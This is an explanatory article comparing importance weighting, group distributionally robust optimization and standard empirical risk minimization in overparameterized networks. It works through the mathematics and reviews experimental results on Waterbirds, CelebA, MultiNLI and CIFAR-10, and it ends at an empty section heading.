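# Importance Weighting and Distributionally Robust Optimization Compared with Standard Training in Overparameterized Models

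## What are importance weighting, distributionally robust optimization and standard training?

A supervised machine learning model takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as the kind of bird in it. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match the known answers for a set of examples. Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), gives every example equal weight and looks for the parameters with the lowest average error. It works well when later data resemble the training data.

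Training data often differ from the data a model encounters in use. A tumour detector may be trained on slides from a few hospitals and then used at another. A filter for abusive comments may be trained on so few comments about some demographic group that it misjudges most of them. Importance weighting and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) are two long-standing remedies, and both change how much each training example counts. Importance weighting multiplies each example's error by a fixed number so that the weighted training set resembles the population the model will face. DRO instead uses a set of possible populations and minimizes the model's error on whichever one gives the highest error.

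Both methods are mathematically sound, but researchers have repeatedly found that they do no better than ERM on large neural networks. One reason follows from the definitions.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution of the training data, $p_{tr}(x,y)$, and that of the test data, $p_{te}(x,y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ is its label. Kimura and Hino (2024) define two classical forms in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input, $p(y|x)$, does not. For example, a clinic may start seeing older patients, while the same symptoms still indicate the same illness. Under label shift, which they call target shift, the frequency of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class,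 $p(x|y)$, does not. For example, an epidemic may make a disease more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray.

Other forms of shift concern data from several sources. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, treats all data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or demographic groups. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but in different proportions. In domain generalization, the test domains are new, as when a model trained on images from some wildlife cameras has to recognize animals in images from others. The distinction is less clear when a test domain is very rare in training.

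*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides subpopulation shift more finely, into four types. A spurious correlation links some attribute of the input to the label in training but not at test time. For instance, most training photographs of gulls might have water in the background. Attribute imbalance means that some attribute is rare in training, and class imbalance means that some label is rare. In the fourth type, some attribute has no training examples, which is similar to the problem of new environments. Real datasets usually mix several types.

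### From the plain average to the weighted one

Let $f$ be the model and $\ell(f(x),y)$ its loss on an example, a number that is never negative and grows as the prediction gets worse. With $n$ training examples, ERM solves

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

If the examples are independent draws from $p_{tr}$, this average is an unbiased estimate of a fixed model's expected loss on new data from $p_{tr}$. It is not in general an unbiased estimate of the loss on data from $p_{te}$. Importance weighting repairs this by multiplying and dividing by the training probability:

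$$\mathbb{E}_{te}[\ell(f(x),y)] = \int \ell(f(x),y)\,p_{te}(x,y)\,dx\,dy = \int \frac{p_{te}(x,y)}{p_{tr}(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\,p_{tr}(x,y)\,dx\,dy = \mathbb{E}_{tr}[w(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)].$$

The left side is the quantity of interest, the average loss on test data. The right side is an average over training data, with each loss multiplied by the weight $w = p_{te}/p_{tr}$. Importance weighting therefore minimizes $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$.

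The form of the weight depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the factor $p(y|x)$ cancels and leaves $p_{te}(x)/p_{tr}(x)$. Under label shift, $p(x|y)$ cancels and leaves $p_{te}(y)/p_{tr}(y)$. Under subpopulation shift, the weight is a group's share of the test data divided by its share of the training data. The identity fails for wholly new environments because it would require dividing by a training probability of zero, and reweighting cannot supply examples that the training set lacks.

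Suppose that 90% of the training patients are young and 10% are old, but the test patients will be half young and half old. The model's average loss is 0.1 on the young and 0.5 on the old, so its average training loss is 0.14 and its average test loss is 0.30. Importance weighting gives each young patient a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each old patient a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted training average is then 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, which matches the test loss.

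The statistician Shimodaira proposed the correction in 2000 for models that cannot represent the true relationship exactly. In practice it can be unstable, because a few examples with very large weights can dominate the sum and the ratio of probabilities is hard to estimate. Kimura and Hino describe a common compromise, also proposed by Shimodaira, which raises the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. This introduces some bias but makes the estimates more stable.

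When classes are imbalanced, each example is usually weighted in inverse proportion to the frequency of its class. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) recall the justification in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. With unlimited data, this weighted loss optimizes balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally regardless of its size.

### Training for the worst case

Importance weighting requires a known test distribution, or at least a good guess. DRO replaces the guess with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of candidate distributions, the uncertainty set, and solves

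$$\min_f \; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

The inner part finds the candidate distribution on which the model does worst, and the outer part finds the model with the lowest worst-case loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early work defined the uncertainty set by such moments. Since about 2013, many papers have instead used all distributions within a user-chosen radius of the observed data. At radius zero, the set contains only the distribution of the observed data, and DRO reduces to ERM.

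Two of these distance-based sets appear often in machine learning, and *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) defines both. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a candidate distribution assigns to training example $i$.

- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ allows any $q_i$ up to $1/(\alpha n)$. The worst candidate then spreads its probability over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses, so $\alpha = 0.1$ means training on the hardest tenth.
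- The chi-square set allows any $q$ with $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (nq_i-1)^2 \le \rho$, which limits how far the probabilities as a whole may stray from uniform.

Neither set needs any information about groups. But Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a large set of this kind contains many distributions that would never occur in practice, and a model trained against them can be needlessly pessimistic.

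### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues worked with a narrower set, which earlier papers had applied to label shift and to language modelling. The user divides the training data into $K$ groups in advance, and the uncertainty set contains every mixture of those groups and nothing else. Write $L_g(f)$ for the average loss on group $g$. The loss on a mixture with proportions $q_1,\dots,q_K$ is $\sum_g q_g L_g(f)$, and since the proportions are non-negative and add up to 1,

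$$\sum_{g} q_g L_g(f) \;\le\; \sum_g q_g \max_{h} L_{h}(f) \;=\; \max_{h} L_{h}(f).$$

The loss on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the highest group loss. It equals the highest group loss only when the mixture consists entirely of the group with that loss, or of groups tied for it. Group DRO therefore reduces to minimizing the highest group loss, $\min_f \max_g L_g(f)$.

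In this notation the methods differ only in $q$. ERM sets $q_g$ to group $g$'s share of the training data, $n_g/n$, where $n_g$ is the group's size. Importance weighting that gives every group equal weight sets $q_g$ to $1/K$. Group DRO doesn't fix $q$ but adjusts it according to the losses.

Finding the worst group at every step and training on that group alone would be the obvious procedure, but Sagawa and colleagues saw instability in an earlier algorithm of that type. Theirs shifts the weights gradually. Starting from some set of group weights, say $1/K$ each, it repeats four steps:

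1. Pick a group at random, all groups being equally likely, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the weight $q_g$ of that group by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Move the model's parameters a short way down the gradient of the example's loss, with the length of the step multiplied by $q_g$.

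In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples instead of a single one. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the weight update for all groups at once, with each group's average loss in the exponent. For example, if four groups each have a weight of 0.25, their losses are 0.1, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.2, and the step size is 0.1, one update raises the third group's weight to 0.28. If the losses stayed constant, that weight would reach 0.65 after ten updates. Usually, though, the heavier weight leads to larger steps towards fitting that group, so its loss falls until another group has the highest loss.

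For convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the error of the averaged solution shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. This guarantee does not cover deep networks, because their losses are not convex. The algorithm's training time was within 5% of that of ordinary gradient descent.

Whether a fixed set of weights can replace group DRO also depends on convexity. Sagawa and colleagues showed that in the convex case the DRO solution also minimizes some weighted loss, although finding the right weights is as hard as solving the DRO problem. Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. In their counterexample, which has two data points and one parameter, the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

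### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues prepared for group DRO. In each dataset, a group is one combination of a label and an attribute that should not affect the prediction.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset of birds, labelled waterbird or landbird, that were cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell whether the hair is blond, and the attribute is gender. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with only 2% of the men. MultiNLI is a language task in which the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence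 contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". About three quarters of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with about 30% of the rest.

The table gives the size of every group. The counts for the two image datasets come from *SAGE* (2026). For MultiNLI, the sizes of the largest and smallest groups come from Yang and colleagues. The other four are calculated from the group shares in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023) and rounded to the nearest 500.

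| Dataset (training examples) | Group | Size | Share | Balancing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (4,795) | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 |
| | landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.5 |
| | waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.4 |
| | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.1 |
| CelebA (162,770) | not blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 0.57 |
| | not blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 0.61 |
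| | blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 1.8 |
| | blond, male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 29.3 |
| MultiNLI (206,175) | contradiction, no negation | about 57,500 | 27.9% | 0.60 |
| | contradiction, negation | about 11,000 | 5.4% | 3.1 |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 0.51 |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 22.6 |
| | neutral, no negation | about 66,500 | 32.2% | 0.52 |
| | neutral, negation | about 2,000 | 1.0% | about 17 |

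The last column is the importance weight that makes all groups count equally. Each of the $K$ groups should make up $1/K$ of the total, and group $g$ actually makes up $n_g/n$, so the weight is

$$w_g = \frac{1/K}{n_g/n} = \frac{n}{K\,n_g}.$$

For waterbirds on land this gives 4,795 / (4 × 56), or about 21.4. For landbirds on land it gives 0.34, so one picture from the smallest group counts as much as 62 from the largest. Drawing training examples from each group equally often has the same effect on average as multiplying the losses, and Sagawa and colleagues used this sampling for their weighted baseline.

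The usual measure on these datasets is worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately. Average accuracy can hide complete failure on a small group. A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, or 95%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero because it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

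The measure is noisy because the rarest group is usually small in the test set too. CelebA has only 180 test images of blond men, so an accuracy near 50% on that group has a standard error of almost four percentage points. The Waterbirds validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as the length of training, contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set on purpose, to get stable comparisons, and warned that tuning would be harder if it were as skewed as the training data.

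### Models that fit every example

An overparameterized model can fit every training example, and typically has far more parameters than examples. ResNet50, the image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, has roughly 25 million parameters for 4,795 pictures. A model that does fit every example interpolates the data, meaning that it makes no training errors and its training loss reaches zero or keeps falling towards it. This is normal for such models. With default settings, the ERM models of Sagawa and colleagues classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group of all three datasets.

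The difference between the objectives disappears when a model interpolates the training data, meaning that it has zero loss on every training example. Its average loss is then zero, and so is any weighted average, because even the weight of 21.4 on a waterbird on land multiplies a loss of zero. The loss on the worst group is also zero. Since losses cannot be negative, the model minimizes the ERM, importance weighting and group DRO objectives at once.

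The standard classification loss only approaches zero, but the conclusion barely changes. On Waterbirds, the balanced loss is at most 21.4 times the plain average, and the worst group's loss is at most 4,795/56, or about 86, times that average. Both therefore approach zero as the average does. The group DRO algorithm also stops changing its group weights, since their multiplier approaches $\exp(0)=1$.

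The underlying principle predates the experiments on deep networks. In *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) described reweighting as a game in which a learner picks a model and an adversary then picks the weights that maximize its loss. They call a model a dominant strategy if it has the lowest expected loss under every reweighting available to the adversary. They proved that when such a model exists, and under mild conditions on the adversary's options, the unweighted solution is also dominant, so reweighting does not improve on it. Their experiments on small datasets were consistent with the theorem. Linear models were vulnerable to the adversary on data about liver disorders and car fuel consumption, but the vulnerability was no longer statistically significant with a more flexible type of model. Sagawa and colleagues made the special case of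 zero training loss explicit.

The theorem concerns expected loss over the whole population, but a model that interpolates is dominant only on its own training sample. Many parameter settings fit the same 4,795 pictures. Some recognize the bird, while others rely on the background and memorize the 240 pictures in which the background doesn't match the bird. The first kind will do well on new photographs of waterbirds on land and the second kind badly, but ERM, importance weighting and group DRO give both kinds the same perfect training score.

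## What did the first experiments on weighted and group-robust deep networks find?

Many different models can fit every training example, so among models that do, the choice between ERM, importance weighting and group DRO matters only if it changes which one training finds. Two early studies tested whether this happens in deep networks. Byrd and Lipton (2019) examined fixed weights in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, and Sagawa and colleagues examined group DRO. Both studies mostly found little effect once a network fit all its training examples, although group DRO still helped on Waterbirds and fixed weights still influenced one type of image network. The effect was much larger when early stopping or a strong penalty prevented a perfect fit.

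### Cats, dogs and seventeen weightings

Byrd and Lipton circulated their paper in 2018 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. Earlier theory had shown that when a straight line can separate two classes, gradient descent on a linear model tends towards the max-margin classifier, whose position depends on where the training points lie, not on their weights in the loss. Byrd and Lipton wanted to know whether nonlinear networks behave the same way.

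Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, to tell 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs. Training lasted 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, which makes 625,000 updates at 16 images per batch. They left one class at full weight and multiplied the loss on the other by 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. Including the unweighted case, this gave 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They trained each version from nine random starting points.

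When dogs are weighted 256:1 over cats, one misclassified dog adds as much to the training loss as 256 misclassified cats. A network that can't avoid mistakes should therefore classify every doubtful image as a dog. To look for this effect, Byrd and Lipton measured the share of images that each network classified as dogs among the cats and dogs in the test set, test images from the other eight classes, and 1,000 images of random noise. Neither label is correct for a truck or a frog, but the network's choice shows where its decision boundary runs far from the training images.

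Early in training, the share of images classified as dogs followed the weights. The networks' shares began to converge only long after training accuracy was perfect, and the networks trained with the most extreme weights took longest. After 1,000 epochs, Byrd and Lipton found no clear correlation between the weights and the share of dogs on any of the three kinds of image. All the unregularized networks ended with a test accuracy between 80% and 85%.

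Byrd and Lipton also compared predictions on individual images, since two networks can label the same fraction of images as dogs but disagree about which ones. For each weighting, they took a majority vote of its nine networks. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a given test image. Among networks with the same weighting but different random starting points, average agreement was 78%. On the other eight classes, the figures were 74% and 71%. Changing the weighting thus seemed to alter the predictions no more than changing the random starting point did. However, the comparison is slightly uneven because a majority vote averages out much of the randomness that remains in single networks, so it could hide a small effect of the weighting.

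### Was there anything for the weights to change?

These results could simply reflect how clear the images are. Almost every photograph of a cat clearly shows a cat, so a perfect classifier would be the best one under any weights. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the experiment after flipping the labels of 5% of the training images in each class.

The flipped labels change what the ideal classifier should do. An image that looks like a cat now has a 5% chance of carrying the label "dog". Let $w_{dog}$ and $w_{cat}$ be the class weights. Calling the image a cat has an expected cost of $0.05\,w_{dog}$, while calling it a dog has an expected cost of $0.95\,w_{cat}$. The better choice is therefore "dog" whenever

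$$\frac{w_{dog}}{w_{cat}} > \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 19.$$

At weights of 32:1 and above, a classifier that minimized the expected weighted error would classify every image as a dog. The networks, which were flexible enough to memorize the flipped labels, did not do this, and the weights had no meaningful effect on the share of images they assigned to each class. The innocent explanation therefore cannot account for the whole result.

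### Other networks, text and a ten-class test

The same pattern appeared with cars and trucks in place of cats and dogs, and with Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent. Byrd and Lipton also took BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it (continued its training) to decide whether two sentences from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus have the same meaning. The weights again mattered at first and then lost their influence.

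BERT models with extreme weights needed more than 100 epochs before their share of paraphrases settled, whereas practitioners usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four. Someone who fine-tuned it in the usual way would have stopped while the weights still had an effect. The finding therefore concerns prolonged training, which many applications of the time did not use.

The experiments on pairs of classes tested whether weights moved the decision boundary, but not whether they improved accuracy under a realistic shift. To test this, Byrd and Lipton used all ten CIFAR-10 classes and a smaller network. They gave one class a share $\rho$ of the total weight and each of the other nine a share of $(1-\rho)/9$, and applied the same weights to test accuracy. This simulates label shift, where the chosen class is unusually common or rare in the test set. Weighting helped early on, but the benefit faded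 as training continued, and some networks needed up to 200 epochs before their accuracy settled. Lipton and other colleagues had used importance weights against label shift on CIFAR-10 in 2018, but had trained for only ten epochs.

Other researchers soon tried to explain these results mathematically. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* presents a formal theory in direct response to Byrd and Lipton, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis model the early phase of training, when weights have an effect.

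### Penalties, batch normalization, dropout and missing data

Byrd and Lipton suspected that importance weights lose their effect because the network's parameters can grow without limit. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its parameters lowers the loss further, and the examples nearest the decision boundary then dominate the loss. This suggested that regularization would preserve the effect of the weights only if it kept the parameters small.

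An L2 penalty keeps the parameters small by adding $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the importance weights still affected the share of dogs after 1,000 epochs. Dropout, another common safeguard against overfitting, randomly switches off parts of the network during training (here, half the hidden units at a time) but does not penalize large parameters. Networks with dropout behaved much like unregularized ones, as expected from the explanation.

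Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on the L2 penalty. An importance weight is meant to reflect how common something will be at test time. If its effect depends on the penalty strength $\lambda$, the same weight of 16 will lead to different classifiers at different values of $\lambda$, and the theory of importance weighting provides no way to choose the right value. Early stopping has the same problem, because the weight's effect then depends on the length of training.

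A residual network, a deeper design that was standard for images at the time, still responded to the importance weights after 1,000 epochs. When Byrd and Lipton removed its batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, the weights no longer had an effect. The parameters of the final layer, which batch normalization did not cover, still became large, which counts against the explanation that rescaling counteracts parameter growth. Byrd and Lipton did not determine the mechanism.

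Byrd and Lipton also tested class imbalance, the usual reason for weighting classes in practice. They removed many of the cats or many of the dogs from the training set and reduced the weight of the other class by the same factor. Removing images clearly made the networks assign more images to the larger class, even among trucks, frogs and random noise, and the weights did not correct this. Since removing examples changed the classifier and reweighting them did not, they suggested that subsampling the larger class might work where weighting fails, provided the training set is big enough. They did not test this remedy, but later work took it up.

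### A small replication in 2025

Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated much of this work on a smaller scale. They trained the same convolutional design for 500 epochs with seven weightings from 128:1 to 1:128, using three random starting points for each. By about epoch 230, the networks classified roughly half the cat and dog images as dogs whatever the weights, matching the true proportion. The share classified as dogs settled at about 30% for images from the other eight classes and was close to zero for random noise. An L2 penalty, but not dropout, restored some of the weights' effect, as in the original study.

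A toy dataset of two interlocking crescents shows the role of model capacity. Logistic regression can only draw a straight line, which cannot separate the crescents, so it misclassifies some points. The weights affected its final boundary by determining which class those points came from. A small neural network could separate the crescents completely, and its final predictions did not depend on the weights.

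Other results from the replication fit less well. When Vo and Truong made one crescent ten times as common as the other, weighting improved the neural network even after 10,000 epochs. On imbalanced images of cats and dogs, weighting failed with or without an L2 penalty. They suspected that the varying size of their training sets had affected this comparison. The penalty may also have been too weak. They used $\lambda = 0.001$, whereas Sagawa and colleagues needed values of 0.1 and 1.0 on imbalanced images, though with a much larger network.

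Their test of covariate shift is uninformative. The network had to tell animals from vehicles while the mix of cats and dogs, or of cars and trucks, changed between training and testing. Validation accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing, for weighted and unweighted networks, and even for a network trained without any shift. Networks of this kind should easily learn this distinction, so a fault in the set-up more likely explains the result than a limit of importance weighting.

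### Group DRO under three kinds of training

Sagawa and colleagues asked a similar question about group DRO, but measured worst-group accuracy instead of the share of images in each class. They trained ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI, starting in every case from a pretrained model. They compared ERM and group DRO under three kinds of training:

- Standard regularization used the default settings, including an L2 penalty of 0.0001 for the image networks and dropout for BERT. Training lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI.
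- The strong L2 penalty was 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, or 10,000 and 1,000 times the default.
- Early stopping ended training after one epoch on the image datasets and after three on MultiNLI.

The table gives their results in per cent. It has no strong-penalty row for MultiNLI because none of the seven strengths they tried, from 0.01 to 10, improved worst-group accuracy there.

| Training | Dataset | Average test, ERM | Average test, group DRO | Worst-group training, ERM | Worst-group training, group DRO | Worst-group test, ERM | Worst-group test, group DRO |
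|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
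| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard regularization, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. On CelebA, both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%, and on MultiNLI they differed by less than a point. The problem on these datasets was poor generalization to new examples from the rare group, since the models had fitted its training examples almost perfectly.

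With a strong penalty or early stopping, the models could no longer fit all the training data, and ERM fit the rare groups poorly. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of its worst training group correctly, yet its average test accuracy was 95.7%. Group DRO classified 97.5% of its worst training group correctly, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test set. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by at most 2.8 points.

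Comparing the methods at the same regularization setting overstates the benefit of group DRO, because regularization lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. On Waterbirds, it fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. Those settings are a poor choice for ERM when the rare groups matter, so a fairer comparison uses each method's best result. Group DRO still leads by large margins on that comparison, with 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

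### The exception on Waterbirds

Under standard regularization, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds and ERM reached 60.0%, although both had classified every training image correctly. Sagawa and colleagues summarized their results as showing no improvement from group DRO, which is accurate for CelebA and MultiNLI but not for Waterbirds. The 17-point gap on Waterbirds is too large to be explained by test-set sampling error, which they put at about two points for such figures in a later comparison on the same dataset. That estimate does not include variation between training runs.

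The exception is consistent with the argument that all the objectives agree at zero loss, because that argument concerns only the score of a finished model, not how training produces it. Group DRO changes the group weights while the losses are still large, which can lead training to a different model that also fits the data perfectly. ERM and group DRO may therefore perform differently on new data even when both fit the training data perfectly, although they performed equally on two of the three datasets.

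Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, also found errors in Waterbirds. Some landbirds were labelled "waterbird", and some backgrounds already contained a bird before another was pasted onto them. A model that correctly recognizes a mislabelled landbird on land is counted as wrong in the waterbirds-on-land group, which usually determines the worst-group score. They corrected the labels, removed the ambiguous pictures and retrained the models. ERM then reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the published 60.0%, and group DRO reached 89.3%.

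Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, confirmed that three species had the wrong label. Their group DRO model scored 90.6% on the original dataset and 94.1% with corrected labels, but they did not report ERM on the corrected version. The 21-point rise for ERM in *MaskTune* may partly reflect different training settings, since it is the difference between a new run and a published figure. Even so, the results on clean data suggest that the original dataset exaggerated the advantage of group DRO, which was 8.5 points in the only direct comparison.

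### Allowing for the size of each group

Even with a strong penalty, rare groups generalized less well than common ones. In the group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group fell by 15.4 points between training and testing, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Ordinary group DRO ignores this difference because it looks only at training losses. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for the expected drop:

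$$\min_f \; \max_g \left\{ L_g(f) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

Here $L_g(f)$ and $n_g$ are, as before, the training loss and size of group $g$, and $C is a constant that the user must tune. The square root comes from statistical learning theory, where bounds on the gap between training and test loss typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This scaling is a rule of thumb, not an estimate for any particular network.

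On Waterbirds, the best value was $C = 2$. The allowance is then $2/\sqrt{56} = 0.27$ for the 56 waterbirds on land and $2/\sqrt{3498} = 0.03$ for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The algorithm therefore treats waterbirds on land as the worse of the two groups until their training loss is about 0.23 lower than that of landbirds on land. At $C = 4$, the correction was too large, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

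With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, which removed more than a third of the worst-group errors. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the groups differed less in how well they generalized, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%.

The adjustment has no counterpart in ERM, because adding a constant to each group's loss can change which group is worst but only shifts the average by a fixed amount. It also doesn't remove the difficulty with interpolation. The adjusted objective can never fall below $C/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group, and any model with zero training loss reaches that minimum. In theory, the adjustment therefore needs something else to keep the losses above zero, such as the strong penalty that Sagawa and colleagues combined it with.

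### Fixed weights against changing ones

A user who knows the groups could also weight them equally and keep the weights fixed. Sagawa and colleagues compared this simpler method, called upweighting, with ERM and group DRO. For each method, they tried several penalty strengths and stopped training at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Group DRO had one more setting to tune, the constant $C$. To limit that advantage, they tried different values of $C$ at only one penalty strength. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with the sampling error after each figure.

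| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 97.0 ± 0.2 |
| Waterbirds | Upweighting | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 95.1 ± 0.3 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 91.4 ± 1.1 | 93.5 ± 0.3 |
| CelebA | ERM | 47.8 ± 3.7 | 94.9 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | Upweighting | 83.3 ± 2.8 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 88.9 ± 2.3 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.4 ± 1.6 | 82.8 ± 0.1 |
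| MultiNLI | Upweighting | 64.8 ± 1.6 | 81.2 ± 0.1 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 77.7 ± 1.4 | 81.4 ± 0.1 |

On the image datasets, upweighting achieved most of group DRO's gain over ERM. It beat ERM by 24 points on Waterbirds and 36 on CelebA, and trailed group DRO by 3.4 and 5.6 points. Those last two gaps are at most about twice their sampling error, so they are weak evidence that changing the weights during training is better than fixing them. On Waterbirds, group DRO's lead may come from the size adjustment. Without it, the strongly penalized and early-stopped group DRO models had reached only 84.6% and 86.0%, less than upweighting, although they had not been tuned the same way.

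These results are compatible with Byrd and Lipton's observation that the effect of the weights fades during training. Sagawa and colleagues chose the stopping point and the penalty based on worst-group accuracy, so they could stop training their weighted models before the weights lost their effect. But that choice required a validation set with known groups, and the Waterbirds validation set was much better balanced than the training data.

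On MultiNLI, upweighting did not help. Its worst-group accuracy was 1.6 points below ERM's, a difference within sampling error, and almost 13 points below group DRO's. Its average accuracy was also 1.6 points below ERM's, a difference well outside sampling error. Sagawa and colleagues thought that upweighting had overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group size is a poor guide to how much weight a group needs, because small groups aren't always harder to fit than large ones. Group DRO bases its weights on the groups' losses, so it can reduce the weight of a rare group once the model performs well on it.

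### When no fixed weights are enough

Better weights might have made importance weighting work on MultiNLI, but such weights are not guaranteed to exist. Sagawa and colleagues show this with a counterexample that has two data points, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The DRO solution, $\theta^*$, has a loss of 0.6 on both points. Two other parameter settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, each do well on one point and have a loss of 1.0 on the other.

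To see why weights cannot find the DRO solution, suppose that the loss of $\theta_1$ is 0.1 on $z_1$ and 1.0 on $z_2$, and that $\theta_2$ has the same losses the other way round. Let the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to 1, with $w_1$ at least one half. The weighted loss at $\theta_1$ is then

$$0.1\,w_1 + 1.0\,w_2 = 1 - 0.9\,w_1 \le 0.55.$$

The weighted loss at $\theta^*$ is 0.6 for any weights, so $\theta_1$ always has a lower weighted loss. If $w_2$ is the larger weight, $\theta_2$ has a lower weighted loss than $\theta^*$ for the same reason. Every choice of weights therefore favours a model that sacrifices one of the points.

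The example requires non-convex losses. If the losses were convex, each data point's loss at the midpoint between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would be at most the average of its losses at $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which is 0.55. The midpoint would then have a lower worst-case loss than $\theta^*$, so $\theta^*$ could not be the DRO solution. Deep networks do not have convex losses, so such cases are possible.

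The example proves that fixed weights can fail, but it does not show how often this happens in practice or that this is what went wrong on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues noted that, under mild conditions, there are weights for which the weighted loss is flat at the DRO solution, though not necessarily lowest there. Gradient descent does not always find the lowest point, so a weighted network could in principle still end up at the DRO solution.

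### Imperfect groups and changes within a group

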